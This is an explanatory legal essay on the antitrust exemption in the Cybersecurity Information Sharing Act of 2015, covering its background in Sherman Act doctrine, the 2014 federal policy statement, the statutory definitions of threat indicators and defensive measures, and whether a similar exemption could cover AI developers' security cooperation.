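# The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and whether its list of protected information could serve AI developers

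## Why competitors feared sharing security information, and the 2014 government statement

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not the federal cybersecurity agency also called CISA) is a United States law that encourages companies to warn each other and the government about cyberattacks. Antitrust law protects competition, chiefly by forbidding rivals to agree on prices, customers or output, and a meeting where rivals exchange information can look like the start of such an agreement. The act's antitrust exemption lets companies exchange certain technical information for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law, provided they do not use the exchange to fix prices or divide markets.

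Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have complained for years that antitrust worries hold back their cooperation on security. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill, modeled on the CISA 2015 exemption, that would protect some of that cooperation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Whether the model fits AI developers depends on what the exemption covers and on the antitrust law it is an exception to.

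### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust statute, outlaws "every" contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Justice Stevens wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the provision "cannot mean what it says", because any contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

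Some agreements harm competition so plainly that courts condemn them without studying the industry. Price-fixing is the standard example, and an agreement between rivals to divide up customers or territories is another. Lawyers call these per se violations. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Despite the name, a company cannot defend an agreement with just any sensible argument, since the judge asks only whether it promotes or suppresses competition.

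Courts normally judge exchanges of information between rivals under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court accepted in another 1978 case, *United States v. United States Gypsum*, that even exchanging price data can sometimes make a market more competitive. But rivals who know each other's current prices, costs and production plans can keep prices high without agreeing to, because each can see that it has no need to undercut the others. An exchange can therefore be unlawful even without a price-fixing agreement.

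A recent example is Agri Stats, which collected data from the largest American meat processors. The government's complaint, published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleged that rival processors sent the company figures from their internal accounts every week, and that Agri Stats turned these into detailed reports on their pricing, margins and inventories. It sold the reports to processors but refused to sell the same information to their customers, or to farmers and workers. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points out, the government treated the exchange itself as the violation, not merely as evidence of a price-fixing conspiracy. Agri Stats replied that its reports disclosed no actual prices and that nobody had shown a market-wide price increase. The judge refused to end the case on those grounds, but the parties settled in May 2026, shortly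 before what would have been the first federal enforcement trial on information exchange in decades, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). As a result, no court has tested the government's theory against a full set of evidence.

The Justice Department can enforce these rules through criminal prosecutions and civil suits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state governments can bring civil cases. Private parties who say that an agreement injured them can also sue, and if they win they collect three times their actual loss. Private suits give a company's lawyers the most trouble because government officials cannot stop them.

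### The fear and the evidence for it

The best contemporary account of how much antitrust law worried people who wanted to share security information is the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, published in March 2015, nine months before CISA 2015 became law. It cites a survey in which more than a quarter of information technology professionals gave "anti-competitive concerns" as a central reason for staying out of sharing programmes, and another of over 700 security practitioners, half of whom named potential liability of any kind as their main reason. These surveys recorded people's stated reasons, so they don't show how much sharing antitrust law prevented. The respondents were technical staff, presumably repeating what their lawyers had told them.

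The Congressional Research Service found no case that directly addressed how antitrust law applies to joint efforts against cyber threats. It expected courts to judge most such efforts under the rule of reason, which depends on the facts of each arrangement, and concluded that companies might face considerable legal uncertainty. It also described agreements between competitors that might violate antitrust law, such as adopting the same security practices and passing the cost on to customers, or adopting practices that left users with a worse product. A company might also have a claim if members of a sharing group excluded it to gain an advantage.

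Even a small legal risk can be enough to stop a company from sharing a warning. Other companies get most of the benefit, while the company that shared it bears the cost of any lawsuit, so a lawyer who advises against sharing gives up little for the client.

### Why a safety reason is no excuse

A newcomer might think that antitrust law, as a law about prices, shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about attacks, since sharing it protects the public. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in the *Professional Engineers* case.

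The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation first and could discuss the fee only afterwards. The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but argued that the ban protected public safety, because price competition would lower fees and tempt engineers to do inferior work, endangering the people who used their bridges and buildings.

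The Society had gathered a large record to prove this. The trial judge made no finding on it, and the Supreme Court held that none was necessary. The Court reasoned that the ban could make engineering safer only by keeping fees higher than competition would have left them, so the Society was admitting the harm to competition and asking the court to approve of it. Congress had already decided, in passing the Sherman Act, that competition serves the public in safety and quality as well as price, and the rule of reason gives judges no power to reopen that decision. The Court also could not see where an exception for dangerous products would stop, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts all cause serious harm when badly made. Such an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court said that an industry that believes it needs an exception should ask Congress, and listed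 some that had done so successfully, including farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers.

Five justices joined this opinion in full. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but declined to go as far on ethical rules in general. The holding has two limits. Any single engineer could still refuse to negotiate on price, because the Sherman Act applies to agreements, not to a seller's own choices. The Court also noted in a footnote that judges had upheld safety-related marketing restrictions that had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public.

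Under the case, companies that want to share security information cannot defend doing so by arguing that safety outweighs a loss of competition. But they can still argue that telling a rival about a piece of malicious software does not reduce competition in the first place. This is a much better argument, and the federal agencies adopted it in 2014.

### Exemption, defence, safe harbor, guidance

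People who discuss legal protection for sharing tend to use four terms interchangeably, but in practice the terms differ in who has to respect them.

| Term | Where it comes from | What it does | Who must respect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A statute | Provides that certain conduct does not violate antitrust law | Courts, enforcers and private plaintiffs |
| Affirmative defence | A statute or court decisions | Frees an accused company that raises the defence and proves the required facts | Courts, enforcers and private plaintiffs, once the company has proved those facts |
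| Safe harbor | A statute or an agency's policy | Protects conduct that meets conditions fixed in advance | Everyone, if it is in a statute; only the agency, if it is in a policy |
| Guidance | An agency | Explains how the agency will enforce the law | Nobody outside the agency |

The Schiff–Banks bill would give AI developers an affirmative defence, which can work differently for a company than an exemption does. A plaintiff could make a developer prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing the listed risks. The engineers' safety argument was also an affirmative defence, and it failed because no statute or precedent recognised it.

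A judge in a private or state case may find an agency's guidance persuasive, according to a 2026 commentary on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles. But the judge may also ignore it.

### The policy statement of April 2014

On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a nine-page *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies said they did so because some companies hesitated to share threat information with competitors after they "have been counseled" that sharing might raise antitrust concerns. They added that they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, a roadblock to legitimate sharing.

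The 2014 statement was about sharing incident and threat reports, indicators, threat signatures and alerts. An indicator might be a malicious web address, the email address an attack came from, or a file hash, a short string of characters that identifies a particular file. A signature is a pattern, usually built from several indicators, that lets software recognise a particular threat. Companies were already sharing much of this information, either informally or through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which individual industries had set up for the purpose.

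The agencies began with their ordinary test for information exchanges. They would normally apply the rule of reason, comparing competition with and without the agreement. They looked at whether the agreement made it easier or more attractive for members to raise prices or to cut output, quality, service or innovation. Information about prices, costs, output or strategy carried more risk than other information, and current or future plans carried more risk than historical information. Safeguards that kept sensitive material out of the exchange lowered the risk.

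The agencies then applied that test to cyber threat information in three steps, starting with purpose. They thought that companies sharing such information are virtually always trying to protect networks and deter attacks, and that this can make the economy's information systems more efficient. This reasoning is consistent with *Professional Engineers*, where the Court gave no weight to a good purpose. The agencies were not offering security as a reason to tolerate higher prices. They treated the legitimate purpose as evidence that the exchange was not a cover for collusion, and the gain in efficiency as a benefit that counts under the rule of reason.

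Most of the argument depends on its second step, that threat information is technical. The agencies gave the example of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a system with useless traffic until it stops working. A company that learns which internet address the traffic comes from can block that address. Unlike the Agri Stats reports, this information doesn't reveal what the company that shared it charges or plans to sell next year.

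The third step, the likely effect on competition, needs little further argument. Threat information is a limited category, and sharing it "appears unlikely in the abstract" to help anyone raise prices or reduce output.

The words "in the abstract" limited the agencies' assurance. The agencies added that such analysis is "intensely fact-driven", and they warned in the last footnote that antitrust issues could arise if companies used a sharing arrangement as cover for fixing prices or allocating markets. The officials who presented the statement were less guarded. Bill Baer, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called the matter "an antitrust no-brainer" (Baer, in *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*) and told reporters that companies engaged in properly designed sharing would not violate the law. A company's lawyer would have noticed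 that the agencies had written only that such sharing was "not likely" to raise concerns.

### The letters of 2000 and 2014

The statement announced no new policy. It drew on a business review letter that the Justice Department sent on 2 October 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research body for the power industry. The department writes such letters to answer organisations that ask whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement.

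EPRI proposed that energy companies exchange two kinds of information. The first was good practice, such as how to assess a system's vulnerabilities or restore service after an attack. The second was weaknesses that members had found in particular products, including the results of security tests on named equipment, which EPRI would also pass to the manufacturers. The programme might later add live information about attacks in progress. Every firm directly involved in producing and distributing energy could join. Members would not discuss equipment prices, or their own prices, capacity or future plans. Neither EPRI nor any member would recommend for or against a vendor's product, and each company would make its own purchasing decisions.

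In its reply, the Department of Justice (2000) concluded that these limits "should be sufficient to avoid any threats to competition", and that the exchange might even help competition if cheaper security led to savings for consumers. It singled out the bans on discussing price, purchasing and future product innovation. A power company could easily follow the last of these bans, but it would be much harder for companies that need to warn each other about their unreleased products.

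In the EPRI letter, the department said only that it was "not presently inclined" to take action, and it reserved the right to sue later if the programme proved anticompetitive in practice. The 2014 statement also cited 1998 letters in which the department had cleared exchanges of information about fixing the Year 2000 computer date fault. In one of them, it had warned that it would object if companies used the repair work as a guise for exchanging prices or agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers. The EPRI programme was the only cybersecurity arrangement the department had ever reviewed.

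The Department of Justice issued a second clearance on 2 October 2014, fourteen years after the first, according to the National Law Review. It covered TruSTAR, a platform on which the security company CyberPoint proposed to collect incident reports from members. The reports would cover current attackers, their targets and possible remedies, and members could file them and discuss them in a forum anonymously. Before using the platform, each member had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information. The department announced that the platform, as proposed, was unlikely to facilitate coordination on prices or other things companies compete on.

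The lawyers Fagan and Dantiki found that the letter relied on the same considerations as the April statement, namely the purpose of the exchange, the type of information and the safeguards. They also noted that the platform was open to almost any firm in good standing with a business registration number, and that all members within an industry would receive equal treatment. In their reading, no single feature decided the outcome, so the letter is a useful template but offers little assurance to anyone whose arrangement differs from it. Getting such a letter also often takes months, according to Just Security, which is too long for a security team that has found a live attack.

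### Why Congress legislated anyway

Within days of the 2014 statement, the law firm Venable wrote in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that the statement might ease some concerns but provided no liability protection or "safe harbor", the main reason companies had supported legislation. A year later, the Congressional Research Service explained the problem more fully. Even if both federal agencies agreed never to bring a case over cybersecurity sharing, an aggrieved private party could still bring one. For example, a security vendor might sue if the members of a sharing group all stopped buying its product after one of them reported a flaw. A state attorney general could also bring a case, and a judge could read the Sherman Act differently from the agencies.

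Agencies can also withdraw guidance. The 2014 statement was based partly on the agencies' 1996 health care enforcement statements and their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in 2023, and both agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines in December 2024, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk*. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace them.

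The push for legislation began before the 2014 statement, so the statement's failure does not fully explain why Congress acted. The Obama administration had proposed legislation on information sharing in 2011, as the law firm Hunton noted when the statement came out, and Inside Privacy's *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) described a legislative effort already under way. Companies also feared liabilities that an antitrust statement could not address. The Congressional Research Service discussed federal and state privacy laws, negligence suits, shareholder suits, and the risk that information given to the government would be released through public records requests.

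The policy statement was issued in April 2014, 20 months before CISA 2015 became law in December 2015, though some 2026 commentary reverses the order. The Mondaq article, for example, places the statement "against the backdrop of" CISA 2015. In 2014 the agencies had no exemption to interpret, so they described what they thought the Sherman Act already allowed. That bears on how much the exemption added. The Just Security article, which supports the Schiff–Banks bill and whose writers had developed their own legislative proposal for AI, concedes that CISA 2015 may not have moved the boundary of lawful conduct very far. It credits the act with a dramatic gain in certainty but offers no measurement of that gain. The exemption certainly had more legal force than the statement. The agencies had written that sharing was unlikely to raise concerns, while Congress provided that it "shall not be considered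 a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

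## What the 2015 antitrust exemption protects and what it refuses

That sentence is in section 104(e) of CISA 2015, which lawyers usually cite as section 1503(e) of title 6 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The exemption has two paragraphs, both in the Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, and companies have to satisfy both.

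Under the exemption's first paragraph, two or more private entities do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange or provide a cyber threat indicator, a defensive measure, or "assistance" with preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. The second paragraph limits the exemption to information and assistance meant to counter a threat to an information system or to the data it stores, processes or carries.

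### Who may share, what, and why

Nearly every company is a private entity, because the definition in the U.S. Code covers any person, business or nonprofit, along with its officers, employees and agents. Employees need the protection too, because the Justice Department can prosecute individuals under the Sherman Act. A state or local government qualifies when it runs a utility such as power or water, but a foreign power never does. An ordinary foreign corporation can qualify, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). This guidance doesn't have the force of law, but it is the government's fullest explanation of the act.

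The words "exchange or provide" cover both a two-way swap and a warning that one company sends without getting anything back. The exemption is narrower about what companies may send. Congress closely defined both an indicator, which is technical information about an attack or a weakness, and a defensive measure, which is a tool or technique that counters one.

"Assistance" is a looser term, and the act doesn't define it. In ordinary English it would cover lending a rival some engineers during an attack, or helping it search its network for an intruder. It is less clear whether it also covers useful information that is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure, such as advice on how to run a security team. Advice is a kind of help, but the second paragraph lists "information that is exchanged" and "assistance provided" separately, which suggests that Congress thought of assistance as work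 rather than data. American courts also tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and the two departments wrote that companies may share only indicators and defensive measures under the act. Either way, the assistance must relate to a cybersecurity threat.

A cybersecurity purpose means protecting an information system, or the data in it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. The two departments expect that how a company shares information, and with whom, will usually reveal its purpose. In their example, attackers have compromised a software supplier. A security researcher who names the supplier to the firms that use its product, so they can look for intruders, has a cybersecurity purpose, but a competitor who passes on the same name to sell its own product does not.

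Many companies will have both security and commercial motives. For example, a security vendor that warns the market about a flaw is also advertising itself. Section 1503(e) doesn't require that security be the only purpose, whereas the Schiff–Banks bill would. It's unclear how much commercial motive a court would tolerate.

The exemption's second paragraph mostly repeats the first, but it specifies what the threat must target. The exemption doesn't cover two retailers who warn each other about a gang of shoplifters, because no information system is in danger. A warning can qualify even if it didn't stop an attack, as long as companies shared it "in order to assist" with doing so.

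The exemption is also limited to sharing and assistance. If five companies circulate a report of a flaw in a supplier's product, they are exchanging an indicator. If they then agree not to buy from that supplier, the agreement is neither an exchange nor assistance, so ordinary antitrust law applies to it. Each company could independently decide to stop buying without raising this problem.

### Which antitrust laws it covers

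The exemption applies to federal antitrust law as the Clayton Act of 1914 defines it, which includes the Sherman Act. It also applies to section 5 of the FTC Act, but only to the ban on unfair methods of competition. The FTC keeps its full powers to enforce that section's ban on unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers.

The definition of antitrust laws includes a state's antitrust law "only to the extent that such law is consistent with" the federal law. Most state antitrust statutes follow the federal ones, so the exemption usually covers them too. Read literally, though, the definition leaves out state laws that are stricter than federal law, which are the ones a company would most want an exemption from. The two departments describe the exemption as covering state laws "consistent with or modeled on" the federal ones, which leaves it unclear whether stricter laws are covered. Other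 parts of CISA 2015 fill most of this gap.

### The immunity from suit and the act's other protections

The most important of these is immunity from suit, under *Protection from liability* (U.S. Code section 1505). A court must promptly dismiss a suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator or a defensive measure if the entity followed the act.

The immunity covers kinds of claim that the exemption does not, including privacy and negligence suits. But it does not mention assistance, so the exemption protects a company that lends engineers to a rival and the immunity does not. The immunity also applies to a "cause of action" in a court, a term lawyers normally use for civil claims. The exemption makes the conduct lawful, so it also protects a company against a criminal prosecution or a case that the FTC brings before its own administrative judge.

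A third provision, section 1503(c), overlaps with both. It allows companies to share indicators and defensive measures "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which the two departments interpret as overriding any conflicting federal or state law. A company that sends a rival an indicator can therefore rely on the authorisation, the exemption and the immunity at once. The exemption is the main protection for assistance. It may add little legal protection for indicators and measures beyond the other two, though a lawyer will find it easier to rely on a provision that mentions antitrust by name.

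The act also largely solves the problem of stricter state laws. Its immunity protects a company from suits under any state's law for sharing indicators. Section 1507(k) overrides any state law that restricts an activity the act authorises. These activities include monitoring another company's system, or running defensive measures on it, with that company's written consent. They cover much of the help one company would want to give another. The act does not authorise other help, such as joint work on tracing an attacker, so a stricter state law might still apply to it.

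Other protections apply only when a company gives information to the government, not when companies share it only with each other. Information given to the government is exempt from public records requests, for example, and regulators may not use it in enforcement actions against a company's lawful activities.

The antitrust exemption itself doesn't require companies to notify the government, have an official present, register, or use the Department of Homeland Security's sharing system. Two engineers at rival firms could exchange an attack signature by telephone and still be covered. This makes the exemption much more practical than a business review letter.

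### What the companies must do in return

Companies that share under the act must use a security control to protect indicators and measures from unauthorised access. They must also obey any lawful limits that the sender places on how they use or pass on the information. Before sending an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows at the time identifies a specific individual and is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat. It can do this by reviewing the material or by using software built for the purpose. The sender's address on a malicious email can usually stay because it is part of the threat, but the recipients' names usually are not.

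It is unclear whether a company that neglects these duties loses its antitrust exemption. The two departments wrote that failing to remove such personal information forfeits the immunity and the act's other protections, and they count the antitrust exemption among those. The argument rests on the exemption's closing words, "for cybersecurity purposes under this subchapter", which could mean that the sharing must follow all the act's rules, or only that its purpose must be one the act defines. On the departments' interpretation, a company that knowingly left a customer's name in a log file could lose its antitrust protection even if this did no harm to competition. A court might well reject such a strange result.

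Either way, failing to meet the act's conditions would not itself be illegal, because CISA 2015 creates no penalty or right to sue for sharing outside its terms. Antitrust law would apply to the company's sharing as it did before December 2015, with the rule of reason and the agencies' 2014 statement.

### The prohibited-conduct clause

The exemption applies "Except as provided in section 1507(e)", which lists seven things that nothing in the act "shall be construed to permit". Four are types of anticompetitive conduct, and three are types of information that rivals might exchange. The table gives an example of how each could arise among companies that share security information.

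| What the clause names | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Price-fixing | Members agree on a surcharge to pay for better security |
| Allocating a market between competitors | Two security vendors agree that one will serve hospitals and the other banks |
| Monopolising a market, or attempting to | A dominant vendor uses its control of a sharing network to drive out a smaller one |
| Boycotting | Members agree to stop buying from a supplier whose product has a flaw |
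| Exchanging price or cost information | Members compare what they charge for a secure service, or what it costs them to run |
| Exchanging customer lists | Members send each other the names of the clients that an attack has affected |
| Exchanging information about future competitive planning | A member mentions a product that it has not yet announced |

Congress gave the clause a misleading title, "Prohibited conduct". The clause only keeps the rest of the act from being used as permission for the conduct it lists, and prohibits nothing itself. The two departments describe this inconsistently in their guidance. They wrote in one passage that the act "expressly prohibits" conduct that would otherwise violate antitrust law, and in another that the act "does not authorize" the listed conduct, which is closer to the text.

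The difference between lacking an exemption and breaking the law matters most for the three kinds of information. Price-fixing is a per se violation with or without CISA 2015, but exchanging costs or customer names is often lawful under the rule of reason. A company that sends a rival a customer list has no exemption for it, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that the exchange harmed competition.

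The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), a report on an earlier version of the bill, explains why. The committee acknowledged that sharing security information might otherwise violate antitrust law, and said that the exemption and the clause should be read together. It did not intend to protect anticompetitive behaviour "under the guise of cybersecurity". The final act was more generous to companies than the committee's bill. Congress added defensive measures to the exemption and dropped a provision that would have denied immunity to companies guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It left the clause's list unchanged.

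The clause can conflict with the definition of an indicator. Information about the harm an incident caused can be an indicator, and the two departments give "remediation costs" as an example of what companies may share. But the clause covers "price or cost information" without specifying which costs. Since the clause overrides the exemption wherever they conflict, a plaintiff who reads it literally could argue that a company has no exemption when it tells a rival what its repairs cost. A court would probably see that a one-off repair bill reveals very little about anyone's future prices. Sharing regular security spending per customer would be riskier, because a rival could use it to estimate what the service costs to provide. Unlike the 2014 statement, the clause makes no allowance for outdated price and cost data.

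### A bulletin between two cloud firms

Suppose two companies compete to rent out computing power and storage. One discovers that attackers are breaking into its customers' accounts, and its security team emails a bulletin to the other. The bulletin contains a signature that detects the attack, a fix, the names of the affected customers, and the launch date of a new security product.

The signature is the easiest item to judge. Congress included signatures by name in the definition of a defensive measure, and the two departments give the example of a signature that a company loads into its intrusion detection system. The description of the attack on which the signature is based would be an indicator. If the rival uses the signature to protect its own network, the exchange is what Congress meant to protect. An email address inside the signature can stay if it belongs to the attacker's operation.

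The fix is also protected if it is something like a firewall rule or a settings change that closes the weakness. If the sender's engineers help the rival install it, that is assistance, which the exemption covers but the immunity may not. The sender keeps its intellectual property when it shares the fix, because the act leaves trade secrets and contracts unchanged. The sender can also attach lawful limits on further use, which the rival must respect.

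The customer names are the hardest item. A victim's identity can be an indicator, and the two departments added examples to their guidance. In one, a cloud provider may give the government victims' names where this helps protect them, since the government can then notify them. In another, a researcher passes a list of a ransomware gang's victims to an agency or service provider able to warn them. In both examples, the recipient needs the names to help the victims. A rival cloud firm usually doesn't need them, because the sender can warn its own customers. The rival's sales staff could also use the names to approach unhappy clients.

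The names of a cloud firm's affected customers are also all or part of a customer list, so the clause probably removes the exemption whatever the sender's motive. The case for sharing a name is strongest when the customer uses both firms and the attackers are moving from one system to the other. A single name sent to the rival's security team for that reason hardly looks like a customer list, though the sender might still be breaching its contract with the customer. The sender could more safely report that the attackers were targeting hospitals, and leave the names to the government or the customers themselves.

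The launch date is an easy case, because it is information about future competitive planning and the rival doesn't need it to recognise or stop the attack. The date the fix will be ready is also a future plan, but the rival may need it to decide how long to keep a temporary defence running, or when it is safe to publish the weakness. If the new product is itself the fix, the sender can share how it works and leave out the launch plans.

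The sender should not lose its protection for the signature by including the launch date. The exemption covers the exchange of "a" cyber threat indicator or defensive measure, which suggests that a court would judge each item separately. The two departments similarly treat sharing the indicators extracted from a compromised computer's hard drive as within the act, though sharing the drive's entire contents may not be. But a plaintiff could cite the customer names and the launch date as evidence that the bulletin was never really about security, and so attack the purpose on which the rest of the exemption depends.

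### An exemption without case law

These judgments are based on the statute's text and the guidance, because no court seems to have applied the exemption. Ordinary web searches returned no such decision and the antitrust passages of the 2024 guidance cite none, though a legal database might contain one.

The nearest case involved a different statute, which gives some antitrust protection to organisations that develop standards. The defendant was AMTSO, a body that sets standards for testing anti-malware software. According to the law firm Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, AMTSO asked the court to dismiss the claims, and the Justice Department intervened to argue for a narrower reading of the statute. Schwabe warned that under this reading, standards bodies would have to prove at trial that they qualified for protection. The court dismissed the claims on other grounds,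 allowed the plaintiff to amend them, and did not decide how the statute should be read.

A company relying on CISA 2015 could face the same problem. Its purpose in sending a bulletin is a question of fact, so a plaintiff who claims that security was a pretext may be able to avoid dismissal until both sides have exchanged evidence, which is slow and expensive. The act tells courts to promptly dismiss suits over sharing indicators and measures, but only if the company shared them in accordance with the act, which the plaintiff would dispute.

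## How the statute defines a cyber threat indicator and a defensive measure

The definitions of a cyber threat indicator and a defensive measure rely on other defined terms, such as "security vulnerability", so whether the exemption covers something often depends on one of those terms.

The current definitions are in section 650 of title 6 (U.S. Code, *Definitions*, 2024). They were in CISA 2015 itself until December 2022, when Congress moved ten of them to section 650 and replaced the originals with cross-references. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a legal research site's copy of the old section, list all ten. Congress did not rewrite the list of information that companies may share. The U.S. Code (2020) has the same wording on "potential harm" and "any other attribute" of a threat, the two phrases that critics disliked most. But section 650 also defines terms for the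 laws that govern the cybersecurity agency, so if Congress changes a definition there for the agency's sake, it will also change the antitrust exemption.

### From information systems to threats

An information system is an organised set of resources for collecting, processing, keeping or sharing information. Congress took this definition from the federal statute on government paperwork and added industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power stations. The definition covers systems regardless of who owns them, including a company's email service and a hospital's patient database.

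A security control is anything that protects a system against an unauthorised effort to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker damages confidentiality by reading private files, integrity by altering them, and availability by locking the owner out. A password is a technical control. Management and operational controls count too, such as a rule that help-desk staff must check a caller's identity before resetting a password.

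A security vulnerability is any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. A programming error can be a vulnerability, and so can a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for anyone who sounds convincing. A weakness can qualify even if nobody has exploited it.

A cybersecurity threat is an action "on or through an information system" that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. Trying thousands of passwords on a company's login page is a threat. A flaw in the page isn't a threat because it isn't an action, so Congress needed a separate term for vulnerabilities. Authorized use isn't a threat either, even if it reduces a service's availability. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave the example of heavy bandwidth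 use, which may slow a service down for everyone.

Congress's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects, such as a blogger's criticism of a bank's security. The committee added that hackers could not use this exclusion to disguise theft or destruction as free expression.

Congress also excluded any action that "solely involves" breaking a consumer's terms of service or licence. If a subscriber breaks a film service's rules by lending a friend the password, two film services cannot treat that alone as a threat and exchange warnings about it under the exemption. The word "solely" makes the exclusion narrow. The committee wrote that conduct such as using an account to plant malicious software is still a threat, because it is more than a breach of terms. The exclusion also covers only consumer agreements, so a business customer's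 breach of contract could count as a threat, but only if it met the main definition.

Protecting a system from a threat or a vulnerability is a cybersecurity purpose. The House and Senate committees that settled the final text wrote in the *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015), published in the Congressional Record, that they intended this to include a "broad range of activities". A company can have such a purpose without being in danger itself, because the definition refers to "an information system", not just the company's own.

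### The eight kinds of indicator

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" at least one of the things in the table below. Most of the examples come from guidance by the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice.

| What the information describes | Example |
|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | An internet address is sending traffic that tests whether a company has repaired a known flaw in its website software |
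| A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | A researcher has found a way into an industrial control system |
| A security vulnerability | A software publisher has found a flaw in its own product |
| A method of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker | An email lures staff to a false login page |
| Malicious command and control | Certain servers are directing a network of hijacked computers |
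| The actual or potential harm from an incident | Intruders have copied particular types of engineering files |
| Any other attribute of a threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it | A group of attackers is active at certain hours |
| Any combination of these | A report links a false login page to the server behind it and the files the attackers took |

Reconnaissance means probing or monitoring a system to find its weaknesses, and it is malicious only when it is connected to a known or suspected threat. The same probing by a tester the owner has hired may not be malicious. Command and control is a method of identifying, accessing or using a system remotely without authorization.

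An incident is an occurrence that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority", or is about to. CISA 2015 did not define "incident" until Congress moved the act's other definitions to section 650, which defines it. An occurrence is broader than an action, so an incident need not involve a threat. If a company's mistake leaves customer records open to anyone on the internet, that could be an incident even if nobody takes them.

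The word "necessary" limits every kind of indicator, including the catch-all for other attributes. Congress didn't define the word. The two departments concluded that it excludes many categories of sensitive personal and business information, and their examples suggest how to apply it. If attackers have sent false emails to a company's executives, the company can usually warn others that "senior management" is the target without naming anyone. But if attackers take over one employee's account at a large corporation and use it to email outsiders, the outsiders need the exact address, because blocking the whole corporation would lose them too many genuine messages.

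Background information can also be necessary. A company reporting that someone logged in at unusual times may include the user's normal login pattern, because readers couldn't otherwise tell what was unusual. The departments seem to ask whether a less revealing description would work as well, which is a stricter test than whether the information is useful.

### Defensive measures

A defensive measure is an "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that someone applies to a system, or to the information in it, to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The departments' examples include a program that searches stored traffic for suspicious patterns. Companies that share a measure may also share advice on avoiding false alarms.

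The definition of a defensive measure omits the word "necessary", so companies have somewhat more freedom when they share a defence than when they describe an attack. The statute's express duty to remove personal information also covers only indicators, but the departments advise companies to check defensive measures for it too, because they often contain indicators.

The definition's main exclusion covers any measure that destroys, disables or substantially harms a system belonging to someone who has not consented, or gives unauthorised access to it. For example, a company might trace its stolen files to the thief's server, break in and delete them, which security specialists call hacking back. This may well limit the damage from the theft, but the program the company used isn't a defensive measure, and the committees' joint statement rules out hacking back by name. Unauthorised access disqualifies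 a measure even if it does little harm.

The definition allows lesser side effects. The Senate committee knew that a defence on one company's network could affect another's, and wanted to protect measures that did no substantial harm elsewhere, even if the company using them had foreseen the effect.

The exclusion does not prevent companies from exchanging malicious software, because the departments count the software itself as an indicator. A company that finds some on its network can send a rival a copy to study.

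### What the federal guidance accepts and rejects

The two departments accept most of what a security team would put in a report on a break-in. The team may describe how the attackers got in and kept their access, how they moved through the network, which types of servers and files they opened, and what they took.

In some cases a company may also name another business. In one of the departments' examples, attackers enter a company's network using login details that it had given only to its cloud provider. The company confirms that someone must have broken into the provider, and may then name the provider to explain how the attack worked. In another example, a firm that investigates break-ins identifies a small business whose hijacked computers are attacking others. The businesses named in such reports could lose customers. The departments consider a company less likely to have a cybersecurity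 purpose if it announces the name widely or in public.

The departments are much more doubtful about bulk material. Network logs or the contents of a hard drive may fall outside the act if a company shares them whole, because most of what they contain will be unrelated to the attack. The departments also list information that privacy laws protect and that is unlikely to relate directly to a threat, such as medical records, personnel files, credit histories, school transcripts and bank statements.

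These warnings are mostly about privacy because Congress told the departments to give guidance on personal information. They are much less help to a lawyer who wants to know when a security report reveals too much about a company's business.

### An ordinary phishing breach

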